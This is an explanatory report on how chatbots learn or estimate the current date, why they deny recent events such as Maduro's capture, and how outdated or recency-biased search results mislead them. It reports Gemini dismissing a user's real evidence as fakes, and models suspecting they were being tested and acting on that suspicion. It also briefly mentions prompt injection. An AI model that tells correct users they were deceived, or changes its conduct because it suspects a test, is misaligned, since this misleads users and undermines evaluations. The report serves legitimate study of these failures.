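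A chatbot that has today's date in its prompt will therefore usually give that date when asked, but may still write as if the present were near its training cutoff. It might describe an election held last spring as upcoming, for instance. Whether this affects its judgement of a news report or a photograph is unknown, because the study tested the verbs models used after a year and did not test their judgements about events. A model that reasons step by step can also compare two written dates, regardless of the verbs it tends to use. The experiments on internal mechanisms used one small open model, and the largest model in the prompting tests had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

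### How chatbots get the date

Most chatbot apps put the date in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the text used since 9 November 2026. It gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of May 2026 and tells it to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone in the present. A placeholder marks where Anthropic's software inserts the current date and time. The model therefore doesn't have to estimate its cutoff or the current date.

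Anthropic has used this formula for years. The July 2024 prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 3 システムプロンプト* (2024) has nearly the same sentence, with a cutoff of August 2023. The current date has since moved within the prompt. The Haiku 4.5 prompt, in an older version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, gave it in the opening lines. The Fable 5.1 prompt gives it once, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, attributes this position to caching. Providers save money by processing the start of a prompt once and reusing the result for later conversations, as long as the text is identical. If the date were near the top, they would have to reprocess everything after it whenever the date changed.

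The date doesn't give the model information about what has happened since its cutoff. According to Willison, Claude 4.6 would deny that Donald Trump was president if its prompt didn't include a line about his inauguration.

Another way to supply the date is a clock tool, a small program that returns the current time when the model calls it. The answer is exact, but the model has to recognise that it needs the date and make the call. Search results help less directly. A news report published on 3 December 2026 shows only that today is no earlier than that. Google recommends combining search with a date in the prompt. Its suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, which the website Tabbit reproduces, tell the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries and remind it that the year is 2026. Without the reminder, the model, which has a cutoff of January 2025, might search for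 last year's news. Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year, since a year typed by hand would need updating every January.

Companies that build products on a model usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Providers differ in how they handle the date there. Anthropic's current *System prompts* says that its app prompts don't apply to the Claude API, so a developer has to supply the date. For the apps, Anthropic publishes only one version of each prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

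OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5, which has a hidden system prompt that includes the current date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked the model for the date through the API without supplying it, and the model correctly answered 15 August 2025. When he added his own system prompt telling it to speak French, only the language of the answer changed. A developer posted the hidden text on OpenAI's forum under the title *TO OPENAI*, and its first two lines give a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 and the current date. GPT-5 also reported an October 2024 cutoff in Qian and colleagues' study, a month later than the official one, so it may have been repeating its prompt.

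Some developers objected to the hidden date. Another thread on the forum is titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. If a test is set in a simulated month and the provider adds the real date, the model receives two conflicting dates, and the real one may reveal that the situation is a test.

Google's Gemini can get the date wrong when it isn't supplied. In June 2025, *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (tanaikech, 2025) reported that Gemini's website gave the correct date, but the API and AI Studio (Google's site for developers) did so only when the request included it. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum, several people report the problem in AI Studio. One user had a file with dates from April 2025, which Gemini described as far in the future. When the user said it was 3 April 2025, Gemini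 replied that it was 3 April 2024 and attributed this to an internal system clock, which it doesn't have. Another reply explained that the Gemini app has tools for finding the date, while AI Studio has none unless the user turns them on.

Even when a model is given the current date, it can still get dates wrong in a long conversation. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a developer whose project was full of references to "yesterday", "today" and "now" reported that Gemini made mistakes even with the date in its system instructions.

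### Estimating the date from the cutoff

A model that receives no date can still do better than assume that the present is its cutoff. Nobody outside the developer can use a model before its release, and people go on using it long afterwards. If *C* is the cutoff, *L* the delay before release and *U* the time since release, then

today = *C* + *L* + *U*.

If a model has a cutoff of 1 December 2025 and is released five months later, its release date is 1 May 2026. If people use it evenly over the following year, the current date is equally likely to be any day from 1 May 2026 to 1 May 2027. The best single guess is the midpoint, 1 November 2026, which is eleven months after the cutoff. That guess is wrong by three months on average, while answering with the cutoff date is wrong by eleven. The year is 2026 for two-thirds of that period and 2027 for the rest, so "2025" is always wrong.

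More generally, if use is spread evenly over *D* months, the best guess is *L* + *D*/2 months after the cutoff and its average error is *D*/4 months. Longer use therefore makes the guess both later and less certain:

| Period of use | Best guess | Middle 80% of possible dates | Average error | Probability of each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 November 2026 | June 2026 to March 2027 | 3 months | 2026: 67%, 2027: 33% |
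| Two years | 1 May 2027 | July 2026 to February 2028 | 6 months | 2026: 33%, 2027: 50%, 2028: 17% |
| Three years | 1 November 2027 | August 2026 to January 2029 | 9 months | 2026: 22%, 2027: 33%, 2028: 33%, 2029: 11% |

These assumptions are roughly realistic for some current models. Claude Fable 5 came out a little over four months after the end of its cutoff month, and Anthropic will not retire it before 9 June 2027, a year after its release. Amazon's cloud service launched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just over four months after the model's cutoff and has also committed to offering it for at least a year. The delay between cutoff and release was about ten months for GPT-5, though, and about two for Fable 5.1. Models can also stay in use for much longer than a year. In June 2026, an Anthropic help page still listed Claude Opus 3, almost three years after that model's cutoff.

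The weakest assumption is that use is spread evenly over a year. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as Anthropic's latest model after less than three months, and many people switch as soon as a new model appears. If half of all use falls within three months of release, the best guess in the example becomes earlier, at eight months after the cutoff. Companies that have built software around one version tend to switch later, so the right estimate may be later for an API than for an app.

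A mistake about the cutoff also makes the estimate wrong by the same amount. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as a year earlier than the official date, so adding eleven months would still give a date a year too early.

Any dated item in the conversation can narrow the range. Suppose a user shows the model in the one-year example a photograph with a caption dated 1 August 2026. That is eight months after the cutoff, which fits the estimate above. If the caption is accurate, today is between 1 August 2026 and 1 May 2027. The midpoint is mid-December 2026, but the actual date is probably somewhat earlier, since people tend to ask about recent pictures.

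## Why models deny recent events

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked four AI services why the United States had invaded the country and captured its leader. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", said that Maduro was still in power and blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

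A model may deny a recent event because it answers from its training data without searching for news, or because it has reports of the event but treats them as fake. More searching would help only in the first case.

### How a chatbot decides whether to search

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so its training data contained nothing about the raid. On 5 January, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), which describes the test, argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center therefore attributed the different answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

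Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. In some systems a separate program, the router, reads the prompt and decides which tools and how much computing power to use. In others the model decides. It is given a description of a search tool, and if it writes a request for that tool instead of an answer, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Either way, the system decides whether to search before it has looked up any evidence about the event. The companies don't disclose which signals they use, but after the Maduro error a Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the answer.

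An ideal router would search whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that the model's stored knowledge would give a wrong answer that a search would correct, *L* is the cost of that wrong answer and *c* is the cost of searching. If a wrong answer costs a hundred times as much as a search, searching is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. The difficulty lies in estimating *p*, which depends on how much time has passed since the cutoff. A model that places the present in late 2024 has little reason to check who governs Venezuela.

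Whether a model searches also depends on the question. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions based on news from 17 and 18 November 2025 and 200 on widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it did. The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 mini never received an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts.

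More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models by adding a point when a model searched and answered correctly, usually subtracting one when it didn't search, and dividing the total by the number of questions. For GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, the score was about 0.84 on questions with a time cue and 0.58 on those without. Unsuccessful searches also lower the score, so less frequent searching may not explain the whole difference. Wired's question, as Slashdot gives it, had no date or word like "latest", so it lacked a cue that seems to prompt searches.

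Models differ greatly in how often they search the web, even when they receive identical questions. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To test whether these habits come from the model or its instructions, the researchers swapped the search instructions of several OpenAI models. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched for 634 prompts, and with those of GPT-5.3-chat it searched for 478. GPT-5.3-chat searched for only 169 prompts with o4-mini's instructions, up from 140 with its own. Instructions matter, but most of the difference seems to come from the models themselves. However, the researchers used reverse-engineered copies of the instructions, which may not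 have replaced everything in OpenAI's own prompts.

Searching every time may not improve answers. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, a language model acting as judge rated its factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.81 when the researchers turned search off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched far more often, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41). *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which noisy or irrelevant results make a model less likely to abstain when it should. For a question about a president's capture, though, a needless search does far less harm than a false denial.

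### Why a missing record becomes a denial

A chatbot that doesn't search can still say that it doesn't know. Whether a missing record counts as evidence depends on the date of the supposed event. If the United States had captured a president in 2023, a model trained on data up to September 2024 would have seen thousands of articles about it. Finding no trace would be strong evidence that it never happened. For an event in January 2026, the same model has no record whether the event happened or not:

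P(no record | it happened) = P(no record | it didn't happen) = 1.

The missing record should therefore not change the model's estimate of whether the capture happened. That estimate should depend on the low prior probability that any given president will be captured, and on the question itself. People ask why something happened more often when it did happen, so the question is weak evidence that the capture took place. Together, these don't justify a statement as strong as "That didn't happen". ChatGPT's answer makes sense only if the model assumes that its records run up to the present.

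Developers can warn a model not to treat a missing record of an event as proof that it didn't happen. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two published system prompts. Anthropic's told Claude that it often can't know whether something happened after its cutoff and should say so. xAI's told Grok that its knowledge was "continuously updated", with no strict cutoff. A model that relied on that statement would have good reason to treat a missing record as proof.

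In the same study, search seemed to hide this weakness most of the time. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, 2,100 in all. Grok 4 answered 95% correctly. On the 25 daily questions from the US and Canada service, it averaged 0.8 errors a day with search and 12.2 without. The researchers say they cannot attribute differences between the products to the prompts, because the models and search engines differ too.

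The form of the question may also matter. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan removed the search tools, the models chose "Not enough information to answer" on between 43% and 77% of the news questions. Mistral Small often chose it even when it could have searched. But every question in their test included this option, whereas Wired's question was worded as if the event had happened and didn't include it.

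### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. Marcus similarly told the magazine that pure language models are tied to the time of their training. The Tow Center objected that this explanation makes users responsible for anticipating routing decisions they can't see. It argued that there is "a product defect" if a company advertises live search but the search fails to run on a straightforward question about current events.

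The Tow Center's own test is weaker evidence than it might seem, because by 5 January there was far more coverage to find and OpenAI could have changed something other than the model. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired and found the problem gone, which he attributed to a patch. But Claude and Gemini had answered correctly on the same morning, so usable reports were already online, and the cutoff is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's failure. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, also questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok within days of the raid and got accurate answers from most of them.

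Perplexity's error is harder to diagnose. Its mention of late 2025 suggests that it may have found outdated pages rather than failed to search. It is also the clearest case for calling the error a defect, because Perplexity advertised "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers to any question". Wired's explanation accounts for why a model without search has no information about the raid, but it doesn't excuse a search product for failing to look it up, or for telling a user who was right that misinformation had probably misled them.

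### Real evidence treated as fake

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. The model insisted that the year was 2024. According to an article on BusinessGhana, Karpathy showed it news reports, images and Google search results from 2025, but it accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had shown it and accepted the date, writing "My internal clock was wrong."

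With search off, all of Gemini's evidence came from a user who could have forged it, so some doubt was reasonable. Karpathy also suspected that his early version had an outdated system prompt. The "dead giveaways" are harder to defend, because the images were real and any signs of forgery Gemini described were not there. A wrong assumption about the date can thus distort how a model interprets a picture, including details unrelated to dates.

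Gemini sometimes doubted recent events even when it could search. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 post by the blogger jefftk, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displays before its answers. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model found correct reports from 2026 but suspected satire or an alternate reality. It described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real models, as fictional projections. For a question about the vice president hosting a radio show from the White House, it called its search results "almost certainly simulated". The system prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, which Gemini treated as further evidence that it was being tested.

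jefftk found that the final answers were still reasonable nearly every time. Suzgun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They sorted the chatbots' errors by cause, including "inference override", in which a model replaces what it retrieved with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of every other model's. But Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7% of the questions correctly, so overrides spoiled about 28 of its 2,100 answers, or one in 75. Doubts about the date probably caused only some of these, since the category includes any belief that displaced the evidence. The questions also began by stating the date, which many users don't do.

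These denials can do more damage in ordinary work, where nobody has asked about the date. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, on Google's developer forum, raoul reports showing the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date and getting the answer that the log had a bug. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a session in Google's coding tool where the model added web links that didn't exist, followed by an explanation that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links. The problem predates Gemini 3. In the earlier thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users complained that the older models treated anything newer than their training data as a typo.

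### How prior beliefs outweigh the evidence

Even a consistent reasoner could reach Gemini's conclusion if it started with bad probabilities. Suppose that before searching, a model gives a probability of 0.01 to the present really being 2026, 0.05 to being in a test that simulates 2026 with invented search results, and 0.94 to the present being 2024. It then finds a page of news dated 2026.

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing such results if that possibility were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Real news from 2026 can't appear in 2024, so the third possibility drops to zero. If the results fit the other two equally well, the probability that the year really is 2026 becomes

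0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%.

The evidence has ruled out the model's original belief, but the model now assigns most of the probability to the explanation that it is being tested. The next table compares this result with that of a model that starts with a more sensible prior, a 0.90 probability that the current date is after its cutoff.

| Possibility | Poor prior | After the search | Better prior | After the search |
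|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date is real and later than the cutoff | 0.01 | 17% | 0.90 | 95% |
| A test with invented results | 0.05 | 83% | 0.05 | 5% |
| The present is still 2024 | 0.94 | 0% | 0.05 | 0% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why more articles don't help. Each new result that is equally likely in a real 2026 and in a test multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so the ratio between them stays at one to five. Even after a hundred such results, the probability of the true date is still 17%. Similarly, the date in the system prompt is evidence against 2024, but a developer would supply it in real use as well as in a test, so Gemini was wrong to treat it as evidence of a test.

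Evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. Suppose each new finding is twice as likely if the date is real. Three independent findings would turn odds of one to five into eight to five, or 62%, and five would raise the probability to 86%. The model with the better prior is already above 86% after its first search.

The prior of 0.05 that the situation is a test isn't unreasonable, because developers do train and evaluate models on invented scenarios, some with made-up documents. The mistake is the prior of 0.01 on the true date. Google didn't release Gemini 3 until November 2025, so nobody outside Google could have used it in 2024. This prior could come from a tendency to assume that the current year is the one in the training examples, which van Adrichem and colleagues measured in other models. Correcting the prior is easier than supplying more and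 more evidence against it.

A model also doesn't have to settle whether it is in a test before it answers. If a test provides a date and search results, the model is normally meant to use them, just as it would be with a real user. The best answer to "Who leads the Department of War?" is therefore the same in both cases, which may be why Gemini's answers were usually right despite its reasoning. Problems arise when the model acts on its suspicion that it is being tested, for example by reporting a bug in a log that is correct.

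### The risk of believing too much

Training a model to accept whatever its search results contain would make it easier to deceive. In August 2024, the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of cases and refused to answer in 31%, according to The Decoder's report on tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. A year later, after live search had become common, the refusals had disappeared and the chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases. Part of the rise came from answering more questions. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share with false claims rose less, from about 26% to 35%.

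Suzgun and colleagues tested the same weakness by putting one false detail in questions about real news. One question asked about a group of six avalanche survivors but gave a description that applied to the nine victims. They recorded whether each model detected the false detail and whether its final answer was correct.

| Model | Noticed the false detail | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
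| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best at noticing false details, but overriding genuine evidence made up a larger share of its errors than of any other model's. Being too suspicious could explain both results. However, Claude noticed almost as many false details without Gemini's high share of overrides, which suggests that a model can resist false premises without rejecting real news. The test can't settle the matter because it covered only four models, with 100 English-language questions for each.

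Judging the current date is separate in principle from judging whether a particular claim is true. If it is 2026, many things may have happened since a model's cutoff, but any particular claim about them could still be false. A model can be at least 90% confident that the date is after its cutoff and still need good evidence to accept that US forces have captured a president.

Attackers can make the problem harder by putting false reports on web pages, or by hiding instructions there for a model to follow, a technique known as prompt injection. Training against such attacks may make a model more suspicious of strange but genuine news, although the published extracts don't show whether this happened with Gemini. A model can reduce the conflict between resisting attacks and accepting genuine news by using a page's publication date as evidence about the present while ignoring any command the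 page contains.

How far a piece of evidence should move the model depends on how hard it would be to produce if the claim were false. Several features make a difference:

- *Who supplied it.* A user can edit a screenshot in minutes. Pages that the model fetches itself are harder to forge, provided that it chooses the search terms and doesn't just follow the user's links.
- *Whether the reports are independent.* Ten websites that copy one news agency's report add little to the original. Ten reporters who each confirmed the story add much more.
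- *Whether opponents agree.* After Trump announced Maduro's capture, both US and Venezuelan officials confirmed it, as Republic World reported. Governments on opposite sides of a raid have few reasons to invent the same story.
- *Whether unrelated details fit.* Sports results, share prices and weather reports that all point to the same month are harder to fake together. Gemini came across such details in Karpathy's session, including Nvidia's market value and a Super Bowl result.

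The last of these is the most useful evidence that the model isn't being tested, but it isn't conclusive, because an evaluator could use another language model to write search results on demand, with consistent details for almost any query. The developer's system prompt is usually the best source for the date, since the developer has the correct time and little reason to give a false one in normal use.

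When a claim is only hours old, there may not be enough evidence to confirm or reject it. A chatbot could then say that it has found early reports, who has confirmed them and when it searched. On the morning of 3 January, such an answer about Maduro's capture would have been accurate even if only one or two outlets had published the news.

### Newer models

Published tests give little direct evidence about the models released in the second half of 2026. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study appeared in October 2026 but used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest model in Amani and colleagues' comparison is from May 2026. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

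Failures to search may become less common. Amani and colleagues also studied 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. On all four services, the share of replies that involved a web search had grown over time, and newer reasoning models searched more often. More searching should prevent some denials like ChatGPT's in January. The trend isn't uniform, though, as shown by the 14% rate for GPT-5.3-chat, a model from March 2026.

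Some evidence also suggests that chatbots are better at resisting false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) described an experiment with NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly pushed back against falsehoods spread by foreign states. They did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. But the experiment used false claims, so it can't show whether the chatbots would accept a true report that sounds just as unlikely.

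Evidence about disbelief is more indirect. Gemini 3 Pro came out ten months after its January 2025 cutoff, so its training data already lacked almost a year of news. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about four months after the end of its cutoff month, so less news should be unfamiliar to it at first. But a model's knowledge keeps ageing after release, and some newer models start from an old cutoff. Tabbit also lists January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which would make that model's knowledge almost two years old in December 2026.

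To find out whether the latest models still deny recent events, a tester would need to ask about surprising real events and equally strange made-up ones, with search both on and off. With both kinds of event in the test, a model couldn't score well by believing everything or doubting everything.

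## When search results are out of date

A chatbot that searches the web can still give an outdated answer, as Perplexity may have done about Maduro, because old pages stay online alongside newer ones. To use a page safely, a model needs information about when the page was written and whether it is still accurate. The model can lose either piece of information between the query and the answer.

### Where dates get lost

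A search usually goes through five steps:

1. *Query.* The model writes the search terms. If it takes the year to be 2024, it may add "2024" to them and get pages from that year.
2. *Retrieval.* A search engine finds matching pages in its index, a stored catalogue of the web, and may attach a date to each.
3. *Ranking.* The search engine, or a second program called a reranker, puts the pages in order. The model usually reads only the first few, so a current page that ranks low has no effect.
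4. *Reading.* Software downloads each page, or takes a copy it saved earlier, and reduces it to plain text. The date can disappear in the process.
5. *Answering.* The model reads the text and decides which pages to believe.

The date a search engine gives a page may not be the date its content was written. For example, a health website might publish an article in March 2024 and correct a typo in June 2026. A crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, visits in November, and another site reposts the article in December. The search engine could date the article to any of these four months, but the advice in it is from March 2024. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that most updates to web pages are minor edits that reset the displayed date without changing the substance.

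A page with an old date can also contain newer text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that had to exclude any news from after a chosen date. Search results often gave the original publication date of pages that had since changed, such as live blogs. The system therefore uses a second model to judge each result by its text rather than rely on the attached date.

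Many pages have no usable date. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to date the pages that three AI services cited and the pages that Google returned for questions about consumer electronics and cars. They searched each page's visible text and its code, including JSON-LD, a block of structured data that browsers don't display. They found a date for 93% of the electronics pages that GPT-4o cited, but only 43% of the car pages that Perplexity cited.

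A model may not see every date on a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put secret codes in different parts of test pages and asked search services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. None of the services returned a code from JSON-LD, a format for structured data in web pages, so a date stored only there would probably never reach the model.

### Old copies of new pages

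A search service may still use an old copy of a page after the website has updated it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer questions from others, and they largely ignore the website's instructions about how long a copy can be reused. To measure the delay, Chen, Canini and colleagues used public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. They asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. The answers didn't show how old the copy was.

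On the morning of 3 January, an eleven-hour-old copy of a news site would have contained nothing about Maduro's capture, though a delay that long makes no difference to most questions. When the researchers asked about 90 home pages that change often, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than a week old. Even after OpenAI's software had fetched an updated test page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content. These tests ran in autumn 2026 but used developer interfaces and mostly cheaper models, such as GPT-5 mini, so delays in the consumer apps may differ.

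Refreshing the copies on a schedule can prevent most of these errors, at least when a company controls the data. In *ChurnBench* (2026), a system made 45 errors from outdated information in 180 tasks when it relied on a 28-day-old store of data, and four when the store was refreshed on a schedule.

### Advice that was once correct

Even a fresh copy with the right date can contain advice that no longer holds. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official guidance or rules (87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies) and checked each against dated official sources. A well-known reversal of this kind is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

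For each reversal, the researchers wrote a question and two short documents, one supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer. They asked the model the question without a document, kept the cases it got right, and asked again with the outdated document. If the model then answered wrongly, they counted the answer as "poisoned", although nobody had tampered with the document.

One outdated document, with a neutral label giving only its year, flipped 30% of the correct medical answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The shares rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew. The neutral figures better measure misplaced trust, because a model that follows the document when told to is doing what the user asked.

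An outdated document can make a model wrongly answer a question it would otherwise get right. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly. When given an outdated document, it got 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly wrong, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the up-to-date medical documents instead, six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions. The models are good at using documents, but they also use outdated ones, sometimes even those they label uncertain. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated medical documents "uncertain". It could answer 49 of the corresponding questions without a document, but it got 36 of those 49 wrong when told to follow the outdated one.

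The documents in this study were much simpler than web pages. The neutral version was a single line containing a year and the old recommendation, while a real page would offer more clues to its age. The published prompts also don't include the current date, so a model that places the present near its training cutoff may underestimate how old the document is.

### The same document on two dates

The experiment above can't show whether a model takes account of time, because its outdated and up-to-date documents say different things. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran another test, using 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave the model the same old document twice, changing only the evaluation date (the date on which the question is supposedly asked). One date was when the guidance still applied, and the other was after it had been replaced.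 The question, answer options and instructions stayed the same, but the old answer was correct only for the earlier date.

The measure is the applicability gap:

gap = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it is superseded).

If a model gives the old answer to 45 of the 50 questions on the earlier date and to 39 on the later date, its gap is 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. A model scores 0 if it ignores the date and 1 if it always switches when it should.

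The researchers compared prompts that gave only the dates with prompts that also said when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

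Dates alone changed few answers. When the prompt also said when the document stopped being valid, the two large models switched answers almost perfectly, so they can clearly compare two dates and act on the result. In up to 20 cases per large model, the researchers swapped the model's internal numbers for the evaluation date between the two prompts. The swap carried over nearly all of the difference in the model's preference between the answers. Some of the model parts responsible also helped compare ordinary numbers, so the models probably don't have a separate mechanism for judging whether a document still applies.

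However, the dates-only prompts don't include when the guidance ended, so the model has to recall the reversal and roughly when it happened, as well as compare dates. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, so it doesn't cover later reversals. A small gap may therefore reflect missing knowledge as well as a failure to use the dates.

The underlying problem is that a publication date shows roughly when a document was correct, but not whether or when it stopped being correct. A law from 1990 may still be in force, while last week's weather forecast is useless today. Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems store effective dates and links between old rules and their replacements. That seems feasible for medical guidelines and software manuals, whose publishers track versions. It would be much harder for news, where a later article often makes an earlier one obsolete without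 mentioning it.

### A preference for newer dates

Models can also give too much weight to recent dates. Fang and colleagues tested seven language models as rerankers, using 129 queries from two standard search test collections. For each query, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added invented publication dates to the passages, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. When the model ranked the passages again, those with newer dates moved up. The average year of the top ten rose by between 0.82 years (Qwen2.5-72B) and 4.78 years (Llama 3 8B), depending on the model and collection.

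The shift is small compared with the 90-year rise in the average that ranking purely by date would have produced. Some of it may not come from a preference for new dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so even random reshuffling would have raised their average. A run with the same date on every passage would have separated the two effects, but the researchers don't report one.

They also tested pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They dated the passage that the model preferred to 1980 and the other to 2025. Llama 3 8B changed its preference in 25% of pairs and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Here too, some changes could have come from adding text at all, rather than from the dates.

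*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models rely on date labels. When models were given a mix of correct and outdated documents, swapping the dates between the two kinds without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

A model can favor documents with newer dates and still rely on outdated ones. The models in the poisoning experiment had only one document, so they had nothing newer to compare it to. When a model has several documents, it can pick the newest without checking whether any of them still applies. This works well for a changing fact such as who holds an office, but it fails when someone reposts an old article with a new date.

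### Ranking with a half-life

Developers can build a preference for recent pages into the ranking on purpose. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses the formula

score = *α* × similarity + (1 − *α*) × 0.5^(age/*h*).

Similarity measures how closely a page's meaning matches the query, with 1 for a perfect match. The second part, freshness, is 1 for a brand-new page and halves every *h* days (the half-life). The weight *α* sets how much similarity counts relative to freshness. Grofsky's defaults are *α* = 0.7 and *h* = 14 days. With these, a new page can outrank a very old one whose similarity is higher by less than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

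Suppose someone asks on 10 January 2026 whether Maduro is still in power. A search finds a two-year-old profile that calls him president, with a similarity of 0.90, and a week-old report of his capture, with a similarity of 0.75. Similarity alone would put the profile first. Under the formula, the profile scores 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63, because its freshness is almost zero. The report scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.74, so it comes first.

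Now suppose that a law student asks in December 2026 whether US courts must defer to federal agencies. The search finds a two-year-old explanation of the Supreme Court's ruling and an older study guide that still teaches the *Chevron* doctrine, which a website reposted last week. If the similarities are again 0.90 and 0.75, the formula puts the outdated guide first:

| Page | Similarity | Apparent age | Score with a 14-day half-life | Score with a 5-year half-life |
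|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of Maduro (outdated) | 0.90 | 2 years | 0.63 | **0.86** |
| Report of his capture (current) | 0.75 | 7 days | **0.74** | 0.82 |
| Explanation of the ruling (current) | 0.90 | 2 years | 0.63 | **0.86** |
| Reposted study guide (outdated) | 0.75 | 7 days | **0.74** | 0.82 |

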